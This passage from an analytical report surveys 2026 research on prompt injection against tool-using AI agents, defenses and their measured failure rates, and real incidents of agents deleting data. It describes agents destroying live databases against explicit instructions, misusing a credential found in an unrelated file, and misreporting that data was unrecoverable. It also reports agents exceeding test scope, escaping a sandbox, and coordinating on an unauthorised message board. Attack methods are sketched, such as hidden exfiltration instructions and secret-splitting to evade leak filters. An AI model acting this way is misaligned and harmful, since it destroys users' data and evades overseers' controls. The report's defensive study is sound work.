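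Low rates on the old tests are therefore weak evidence of safety. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a study that cut the success rate to zero on four public benchmarks with a simple filter and concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections by nine properties, including whether the text comes from a trusted source, whether it waits for some condition, and whether it changes the agent's memory. Most of the nine benchmarks it examines cover only a small part of the possible range, and even combined they leave 13% of the possible pairings of properties untested. A benchmark with thousands of one-off commands reveals little about an injection that the shop's assistant saves in the internal notes and obeys only when Ben next writes, because that injection both changes memory and waits for a condition.

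Newer tests generate attacks tailored to the agent being tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, on which AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defense. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but the agent then completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. With the filter on, generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% on banking tasks. Testing the filter with only the fixed attack would therefore have made the agent look immune.

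People can also adapt their attacks. Gray Swan, a security firm, held a three-week public competition with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also show no sign of it in its final answer. In one of these, which required no tool for sending data, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

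### Tests with much higher rates

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten existing MCP servers instead of writing simplified tools for the test. The servers offered 122 tools for managing cloud computers, databases, email and files. A language model wrote 100 honest requests and 50 malicious ones, giving each malicious request a plausible reason that fit the context. The honest requests needed an average of 5.67 tools each. The agents either chose each step after seeing the result of the last or planned the whole task first. The researchers paired each honest request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which gave 500 cases for each model in each of these two modes.

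| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because the plan kept them closer to the original request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to support that, and GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate of the four when it planned first. Zhang and colleagues also don't explain how they judged whether an attack had succeeded, so their rates may not be comparable with those from AgentDojo's strict check.

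*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that help run computer networks. The agent received a task from an operator, along with a ticket, log or chat message, and picked one of six mock tools. Four tools read information, one opened an incident ticket, and one changed the network's configuration. Half of the 80 attack scenarios were weak, with blunt commands to ignore policy, and half were strong, with claims such as a manager's fake approval. Three small models each ran all 80 scenarios, for a total of 240 runs per defense.

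| Defense | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Rules repeated after the ticket | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Markers around the ticket | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| A second pass by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Configuration tool always blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
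| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second pass, the model judged the proposed action without seeing the ticket. This pass let through 10% of attacks overall, but 28.75% with Qwen2.5-7B and none with Llama3.1-8B. An operator who chose this defense after testing it with Llama would be far more vulnerable after switching to Qwen.

Blocking the configuration tool stopped every malicious change. The remaining 5% must have involved another tool, and in some scenarios the benchmark also counts reading the network's internal layout as unsafe. But the block was useless in practice because it also stopped all 30 runs in which a change had genuine approval.

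The policy gate is ordinary software that allows a configuration change only if a separate record shows a current approval for that tool, device and change. It let all 30 approved changes through. The usual statistical upper limit for a result of 0 in n runs is

z² ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96,

which gives 1.58% for 240 runs. But the gate's result does not depend on luck. None of the attack scenarios had a genuine approval, and the attacker could not forge one, so the gate was bound to block them. What matters in a real deployment is whether the approval record is out of the attacker's reach. If the shop allowed a change of email address only when a "confirmed" box was ticked, and update_record could tick the box, the gate would be worthless.

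Shayoni and colleagues used models with only seven or eight billion parameters, much weaker than those in commercial assistants, and tested a single choice of tool. The 82.5% attack success rate without defenses is therefore a poor estimate for the shop. The ranking of the defenses is more likely to hold there, because the gate doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Many tests judge an agent by its final answer, which may not reveal a leak. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent that automatically loads a preview of any web address a user mentions. The user asked it to summarise a page whose hidden description told the agent to "verify connectivity" by sending a private key to the attacker's server. The researchers recorded what reached that server and found that about 89% of 480 runs leaked data. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of those leaks,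 so about 85% of all runs leaked data and still passed the check.

The attack could also split the secret across several requests, which reduced how much any single request revealed by 73% and got past simple leak filters. Lan and colleagues used one small model, gave it hardly any instructions beyond how to call tools, and put the secret directly in its context. These choices made the attack easier, so the size of the blind spot is the more useful finding.

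### Why the rates differ so widely

Attacks succeeded at most 8.5% of the time against each GPT-5 model in the Gray Swan competition, yet GPT-5 failed in 71 to 90% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones by beginners, and usually required the agent to hide what it had done. Zhang and colleagues used polished requests and don't mention requiring concealment.

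Even within the competition, the success rate depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 8,648 of these succeeded. This is a success rate of 12.8% for submissions and 3.2% for all attempts.

An attacker who can keep trying cares less about the rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

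1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If attempts were independent, an attacker with an 8.5% chance per attempt would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At 0.5%, that would take 139 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a text that fails once may well fail again, but Dziemian and colleagues found that successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. Opening a ticket at the shop is free, so an attacker could easily open 139 unless somebody noticed them.

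Attackers succeed even more often if they learn from each failure. *IterInject* (2026) ran InjecAgent's goals against four recent open-weight models, with 248 cases each, and rewrote the attack text after every failed attempt. The original texts succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases (2%), and rewriting raised the total to 635 (64%). The gain varied by model, with successes rising from 1 to 86 on GLM-5.1 and from 8 to 237 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A published rate for a fixed text is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed if they can see how the agent responds. The shop's customers can see its responses once send_reply answers them directly.

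An attack's success also depends on when the planted text reaches the agent. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) took 27 attacker goals from AgentDojo but injected the text while the agent was planning its task. Without a defense, these attacks succeeded in 47.3% of runs on GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, far above the rates for plain commands in tool results. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), each turn of delay before the planted text appeared cut the odds of success by about two-thirds. At that rate, an attack that works half the time on the first turn would work about 25% of the time on the second and 10% on the third. Part of the drop occurred because agents often finished a short task before they reached the planted text, so delay may offer less protection in longer tasks.

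Attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague, perhaps because an agent that has to work out what to do is more open to suggestions. *AutoDojo* grouped the user's tasks in a simulated bank by how much they left to the agent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the task left the action open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. An employee who tells an agent to "deal with this ticket" therefore probably takes a greater risk than one who asks it whether a parcel has shipped.

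Simulated tools can raise or lower the measured success rate. A mock tool usually carries out any call the model makes, while a real service may reject the call or require another login. The competition also showed attackers the conversation in advance and told them the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but attackers could not continue over several turns.

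### Theft goals and tampering goals

Few studies report separate rates for stealing data and damaging it. Zhang and colleagues do, and the averages below weight their four models equally.

| Attacker's goal | Step by step | Planning first |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | 90.5% | 80.1% |
| Tampering with work, such as task lists | 93.9% | 83.6% |
| Destroying data | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| Disrupting cloud systems | 88.6% | 74.1% |
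| Exhausting resources | 83.2% | 74.6% |

Tampering succeeded slightly more often than theft, and the researchers suggest that models are less likely to treat a mild action, such as mislabeling an unfinished task, as suspicious. The models asked for confirmation more often when an action was drastic and irreversible. The shop therefore has reason to worry about small edits, because the assistant may question a command to delete every customer, but a command to mark one order "delivered" looks like its normal work.

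*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found a similar pattern in attempts to plant false entries in an agent's memory. With GPT-5.4, attackers succeeded in 26.1% of attempts when the entry was meant to steal data or compromise privacy, 35.4% when it contained made-up facts about the user, and 42.7% when it promoted a product. Success rates varied more by model than by goal. For data theft and privacy attacks, the rate was 27.3% with DeepSeek-v4 and 0.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

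In contrast, *IterInject* found that on all four models, attacks that stole data needed fewer rewrites than attacks that harmed the user directly. This may be because the two categories contain actions of different severity. InjecAgent's direct harms may look more alarming than mislabeling a task, and a request for data may look routine. On this evidence, neither theft nor tampering is consistently easier, so developers can't assume that a model that refuses to leak a file will also refuse to alter one.

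### Does write access itself raise the rate?

The obvious experiment would give the same agent the same attacks twice, once with write tools and once without. Part of its result is known in advance. If the attacker's goal requires a particular tool, then

success rate = P(the agent can call the tool) × P(it carries out the goal, if it can).

Without update_record, the first factor is zero, and nobody can make the assistant change Ben's address, however easily the model is fooled. The zero follows from the missing tool, so it is not evidence of how well the model resists attacks. Experiments are needed only to measure the second factor and any effect that a new tool has on the rest of the agent's behavior.

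The closest test with an attacker is a small pilot in Rai's *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026). An agent running Qwen3.8-27B worked in a simulated company with 42 tools, and Rai planted attacks in the tools' results. The pilot compared different ways of giving the agent access to the tools, with six tasks and 108 runs for each. 14.8% of the attacks succeeded when the agent saw every tool, and 9.3% succeeded when it searched for tools and combined them in short scripts. None succeeded when a smaller model first chose the tools for the task, about 2.4 on average, and the agent then wrote scripts with those.

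Rai calls the zero success rate "largely structural", because the tools the attacker needed were usually not among the 2.4 selected on average. The fairer baseline is 9.3%, since the agent wrote scripts in both arrangements. Even then, the selection removed read tools along with write tools, so the pilot doesn't isolate the effect of write access. Only one style of attack text worked, and Rai wrote both the attacks and the defense.

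An attacker may also be able to influence which tools the selector chooses. When a malicious tool's description contained an instruction to always choose that tool, a general language model acting as selector did so in 39 of 39 tasks. Hiding tools that a task doesn't need is still sensible, but the component that decides which ones to hide should not follow instructions in the tools' descriptions.

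Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested seven commercially hosted models in an email, calendar and file system. One setup showed the agent whichever tool offered the shortest way to finish the task. The other also hid high-risk tools until a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, authorised them. Attacks triggered a high-risk call in 25% of runs on each model in the first setup and in none in the second.

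Seven models of very different sizes all called the targeted tool every time it was visible, which was in exactly 25% of the runs. This uniformity probably came from the test itself, which forced the model to select a tool wherever the interface allowed it, so a model could hardly refuse. The second factor in the formula, the chance that a model calls a visible tool, was therefore 1 by design, and the study measured only the first, the chance that the tool is visible. The study is good evidence that hiding a tool works, but it doesn't show how often a model would misuse a tool if it were free not to call it.

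A reasonable way to test a system's other protections is to set the second factor to 1, which assumes that every attack on the model succeeds. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) grades attackers from naive to adaptive and ends with a fully compromised model that obeys every injected command. If the shop's software can prevent unauthorised changes even from such a model, the shop doesn't need to know how often attacks on its assistant succeed.

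Experiments without an attacker come closer to isolating the effect of tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave models identical requests and rules for a simulated bank, with or without a tool for transferring money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger ones. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never proposed breaking the rules. With it, the model broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. In one example, the model refused a request to transfer $2,000 when it had no tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had one.

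A forbidden transfer is impossible without the tool, so the rise from zero again follows from the setup. But the setup doesn't explain why Llama could state the rule correctly and still break it. Because of this gap, a shop can't judge how its assistant will use update_record by asking what it would do. Mistral 7B, by contrast, obeyed the rules in every plain request even with the tool, but without the tool its advice broke them in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. Both models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

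In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied both the tools and the agent's knowledge of the rules. Five newer models carried out legitimate tasks that they could always finish in a permitted way. Partway through half of the runs, the agent gained access to a tool whose use would exceed its authority. The software that summarised the conversation to save space dropped the rules in half of the runs with the extra tool and half of those without it. Each combination had 300 runs.

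| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent still has the rules | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary dropped the rules | 0% | 55% |

The zeros follow from the experiment's setup, but the right-hand column shows how often the new tool led to violations. With the same tool, violations were about six times as common when the agent had lost the rules. In ten further kinds of work, all under time pressure, agents without the rules broke them in 62% of runs, while agents with the rules never did. In one of these, handling customer refunds, agents without the rules made unauthorized payments in 48% of runs. The danger of a write tool therefore depends partly on what the agent's software keeps when it shortens a long conversation, which a developer may not think of as a security setting.

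Agents can also use more authority than they need when a standard tool fails. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) used ToolPrivBench, a test that offers an agent a standard tool and a more powerful substitute, then makes the standard tool fail temporarily. The untrained agent used unnecessary authority in 45.2% of cases, and a prompt explaining the principle of least privilege reduced this only to 41.2%. Both tools were available throughout, so these rates reflect the agent's choice.

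Nobody appears to have published a test that isolates the effect of write access when an agent is under attack. A good test would need to let attackers choose their own goals, because a fixed goal that requires a write tool can never succeed when the tool is missing. For example, a shop could run two copies of its assistant on the same tickets, one with update_record and one without, and let the same attackers do as much harm as they could through each. Some would mislead an employee through the copy without the tool and change records through the other. The shop could then compare the total losses, including those that appeared only in later sessions.

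## Deployed agents: the tools they hold and the damage reported

Laboratory tests measure what agents do with tools researchers give them. It is harder to find out how many deployed agents have such tools and how often they do damage with them, because companies keep their agents' logs private. The public evidence is mostly the tools that developers publish and the accounts people write after something goes wrong.

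### 177,436 public tools

Stein, who works at the British government's AI Security Institute, gathered public MCP servers created between November 2024, when the protocol came out, and February 2026. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Most of the servers came from GitHub, and the rest from a directory called Smithery. Stein started with 73,338 candidates and discarded duplicates, servers that no other user had starred, and entries that weren't MCP servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Stein had a language model classify the tools from their published descriptions, rather than relying on labels that servers can give their own tools, such as readOnlyHint.

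| Class | What the tool does | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads data | Searching the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Plans or analyses | Running a simulation | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent | Sending an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the tools that developers publish only read data, but people mostly install ones that take actions. The table covers the whole period, but the monthly share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

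General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any command, account for much of this rise. They make up only about 14% of published tools, but their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%. Tools that can act made up 94% of those general-purpose downloads, while tools that only read are nearly all narrow. The agents that can change the most therefore tend to have the tools whose effects are hardest to predict from a description.

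Stein's classes don't quite separate the tools that can write or send data from those that can't. Internet search is classed as perception, but Notion's search tool sent a client list to an attacker's server. Tools that manage an agent's memory are classed as reasoning, but a false entry in memory can mislead the agent in every later session. The share of downloads that went to tools capable of lasting harm is therefore probably higher than the share classed as action.

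The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about a 34-fold increase. Public tools of every kind grew about 36-fold over the same months, so payment servers roughly kept pace with the rest. Finance stands out more clearly in Stein's comparison, which matches tools to occupations and uses a US survey of how much workers say their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as running computer systems, but high-stakes financial jobs have more of them than the general pattern predicts. Medical tools, by contrast, may process an image but don't authorise a prescription. Stein also sees a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse than bank transfers.

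### Installing a tool is not using it

Stein estimates usage from download counts, which he could find for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download records that somebody installed a server, and he counts it as one use of every tool on that server. Suppose the online shop's assistant gets its tools from one server, with three perception tools for looking things up and two action tools that write (send_reply and update_record). One installation adds three perception uses and two action uses, so the action share is 40%. If the assistant then looks things up 990 times for every ten times it writes, the true share is 1%. The method could also understate the action share for an agent that writes constantly and seldom reads.

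Download counts also miss servers that run remotely and ready-made connectors that users switch on inside a chat program. They overrepresent programmers, whose tools account for about 90% of server downloads. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect which tools developers try, not which they rely on every day. A few popular servers can also shift the totals, since those from registered companies account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

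The model's classification of tools is a smaller concern. Human experts agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% of the time on whether it was general-purpose. The lack of data on private tools is a bigger problem, because a company's agents may use hundreds that nobody outside can see. The direction of the change is therefore better established than the 65% figure, and neither shows how many calls go wrong.

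Stein cites a survey of companies using agents, which found that 68% typically allow an agent at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This limits how far an agent can stray from its task, but an agent can still delete a database in a single step.

### Replit, 2025

In the best-known early case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' finished programs. Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives.

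Replit let the agent work directly on the live database, so it didn't need to find a password. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction had been clear, but it was only text in the model's context, and the software that carried out the deletion did not check it.

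### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a login that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent sent it to Railway in a one-line web request, and Railway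 deleted the volume that held the live data.

Several barriers that might have stopped the deletion were missing or too weak.

- The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. As the agent later quoted the rule, it referred to commands for git, the program that records versions of code, and the agent had used a web request. Even a broader rule would only have been advice to the model.
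- The token worked in the live environment as well as in staging, so keeping the agent's task in staging did not confine its effects.
- A person who deletes a volume on Railway's website has 48 hours to change their mind. Railway's interface for programs carried out the same command at once.
- Railway stored the customer's backups with the volume, so they disappeared from view along with it.

The agent had a command line and could read files, but it had no tool for deleting databases. One of the files contained a password that let it do so. A reviewer who listed the agent's tools would have found nothing about Railway. To discover the risk, they would have had to search the same files for passwords and work out what each one gave access to.

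Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over an account and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens did exist, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

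The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. The only option on Abdelwahab's list with permissions that detailed is meant for outside applications that act for a user. A token confined to staging would have protected the live database. But if Crane had needed to change domains in the live environment, a token confined to that environment might still have been able to delete the volumes there.

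In a later account, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) wrongly states that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud. Both first-hand accounts contradict this, and a reader who relied on Smith would check the wrong credentials.

At first the loss looked permanent. Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but they were still in the billing system, which kept charging them.

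Railway then recovered the whole database, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those that programs request.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from a conversation that already contains the rules, the damage and an angry question. The record of the web request is better evidence, and it points to the token and the missing delay.

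### Two deletions in autumn 2026

In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analysing old stock-option prices. One of its last tasks was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers that make a folder stored elsewhere appear in a second place. Removing a junction is harmless, but the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the live project's files inside them.

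The agent was presumably running with the developer's own access to the machine, so it needed no special credential. An isolated environment that could not reach the live folders would have contained the mistake. The deletion also damaged the project's git history beyond recovery, and Reddit users criticised the developer for not keeping a copy on another machine. Files were deleted at about 470 a second, so even someone watching the screen would have had little chance to save much.

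TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is based on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted. SC Media UK summarised the TechRadar article, so both rely on the developer's account alone. The mechanism is plausible, because programs that delete folders have long had to handle such pointers carefully, but no one else has confirmed the number of files or the cause.

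In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of the athletic competition show *The Challenge*, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said someone had given the agent access to the production server. No report explains what the agent was supposed to do there. The backup system had failed, so the producers must re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage.

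TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI. Both explanations could be true, since a person must have given the agent access and a person was probably responsible for the backups. A count of agent accidents would include this one if it relied on Aftonbladet's sources, but not if it relied on TV4's statement.

In all four cases, the final loss depended on whether a copy of the data survived somewhere the deletion had not reached. PocketOS got everything back because Railway had such a copy, although Crane didn't know about it. The developer with the stock-option software had no such copy.

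### From cases to a rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, covers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if businesses find the number alarming. That is a reason to ask what counted as damage and who confirmed it, though it doesn't mean the cases are false.

Nobody appears to have published an academic count to compare with Cyera's figure of 188. The nearest public catalogue is the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports of harm from any kind of AI. Its *Railway API* page lists the deletion at PocketOS as incident 1469, but that number includes failures that have nothing to do with agents or tools, so it can't be used to confirm or refute Cyera's figure.

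Even a perfect list of published cases would not reveal how often agents do damage. The number of such cases is roughly

published cases = runs × chance of damage per run × chance that the damage becomes public.

Only the number of published cases, 188, is known. If agents had completed a billion runs and 1% of accidents had become public, those cases would imply damage in about one run in 53,000. With ten million runs and the same 1%, the rate would be about one in 530. With a billion runs and half of all accidents made public, it would be about one in 2.7 million. Uneventful runs don't make the news, so published cases can't be used to choose between these estimates.

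A rising number of cases doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous either. In Stein's data, monthly downloads of MCP servers grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in just over a year, a factor of 175. If agent runs grew as fast and the chance of damage per run fell by 90%, accidents would still increase more than seventeenfold.

Some kinds of damage are also more likely to become public than others. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about accidents, and a small firm can lose customers by admitting one. Deletions are hard to hide because something people need is suddenly gone, and all four cases above are deletions. In Laban and colleagues' document-editing experiment, however, the strongest models mostly altered content instead of removing it. If deployed agents behave the same way, wrong figures in ledgers and customer records may be far more common than the published cases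 suggest, and many owners of those records won't know about the errors.

Other errors inflate the numbers. The first account of an accident often comes from someone still losing money, as Crane was, and a list compiled that weekend would have recorded three months of lost data. Later articles repeat one another, so a careless count may include the same accident twice. Some of the damage would have happened without an agent, since people also delete live databases by mistake. Finding out whether agents make things worse would require comparing them with employees doing the same work with the same access.

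AI companies can search for incidents more thoroughly than outsiders because they have the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

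Choosing the right denominator is still a matter of judgment. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is lower partly because the wider search deliberately included many transcripts from other kinds of work, where a break-in was much less likely. For a company estimating the risk of a new tool, the useful denominator is the number of runs in which the agent had that tool and could have done damage with it. The missed incident also shows that a count can be too low even when the investigator owns all the records.

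### Models that exceed their instructions

Most of the detailed evidence from 2026 on misalignment, where a model pursues something its user did not ask for, comes from tests of hacking ability. In these tests, developers switch off safeguards that protect ordinary users.

In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. The Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

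The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts are more ambiguous. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As at PocketOS, people were relying on a boundary that didn't exist. A model that attacks a real company believing the company is simulated is mistaken about its surroundings, and the testers had caused that mistake.

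None of this shows how often a model would cross a boundary in an ordinary business. The shop's assistant is not asked to break into networks, and the shop would not switch off its safeguards. But the tests do show that a model can cross a boundary while trying to finish its assigned task, without an attacker or a hidden goal of its own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers much worse outcomes. It argues that severe misalignment throughout the company's current models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from Anthropic's internal use of the models than from customers' use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe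 was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. The review's reasoning still matters to anyone giving an agent new tools. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the next model may not be safe. A low risk of catastrophe also doesn't mean a low risk of ordinary damage, since a model with no hidden aims can still wipe a customer database.

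### Many agents on one model

So far each accident has involved one agent and one owner. Stein argues that the danger changes when many agents run on the same model. Unrelated companies may use assistants built on one model, so a flaw in it would affect every assistant, and a faulty update could make them all fail together. If the assistants have tools for payments or critical systems, many organisations could suffer damage at once.

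This matters even if the average risk stays the same. For example, suppose 1,000 shops each run an assistant that has a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting the shop's records on any day.

| | Failures independent | Failures from one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of shops hit per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that ten or more are hit on the same day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worst day in a typical decade | A handful of shops | All 1,000 shops |

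When failures are independent, a hosting company such as Railway can help each customer in turn, and an insurer can base its prices on the average loss. When failures share a cause, there are none for years and then every shop needs help in the same hour. Real assistants would fall between the two columns, because shops give the model different tools and instructions. Shops that grant narrow permissions might escape a fault that ruins the others.

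The same reasoning applies when one agent in a business changes customer records and a second agent checks the changes. The check is less reliable if both run on the same model, because both may misread a ticket in the same way. Using a different model for the check would help catch such errors.

Agents that can write messages to one another can also combine their efforts to cause damage. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. Two METR staff members and an outside contractor investigated, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. The agents were being tested for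 hacking ability with certain safeguards off, so the case is poor evidence of what office assistants would do.

Stein describes the broader dangers of agents acting at scale as mostly theoretical. One example is an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash. This has not happened. Some regulators already track how many critical institutions depend on the same few models, and Stein proposes that they also track which tools those institutions' agents hold. This would distinguish banks that use a model to summarise documents from banks that use the same model to move money.

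## Trials of safeguards at the tool boundary

People who build agents disagree about what makes a write-capable tool safe enough to install. Willison trusts only removing a capability or enforcing a fixed rule that no text can override, and Meta's Rule of Two reflects much the same view. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues instead that trained models and automatic checks now catch more dangerous actions than the people who used to approve them. Anthropic's standard of comparison is a tired user, while Willison judges the same check by whether it would stop an attacker who can keep trying.

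### Human approval and auto mode

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands before it runs them, and users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than yet another command in a long series. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval requests switched off.

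Auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026, replaces the requests with automatic checks.

1. When Claude reads a web page, a file or another tool result, a probe looks for attempts to hijack the model and adds a warning to the context if it finds one.
2. Claude chooses a command. The user's own permission rules apply first, except for any that are broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code.
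3. A classifier blocks the command if it looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, belong to a category it should never approve.
4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back the approval requests.

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught commands the other missed.

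| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
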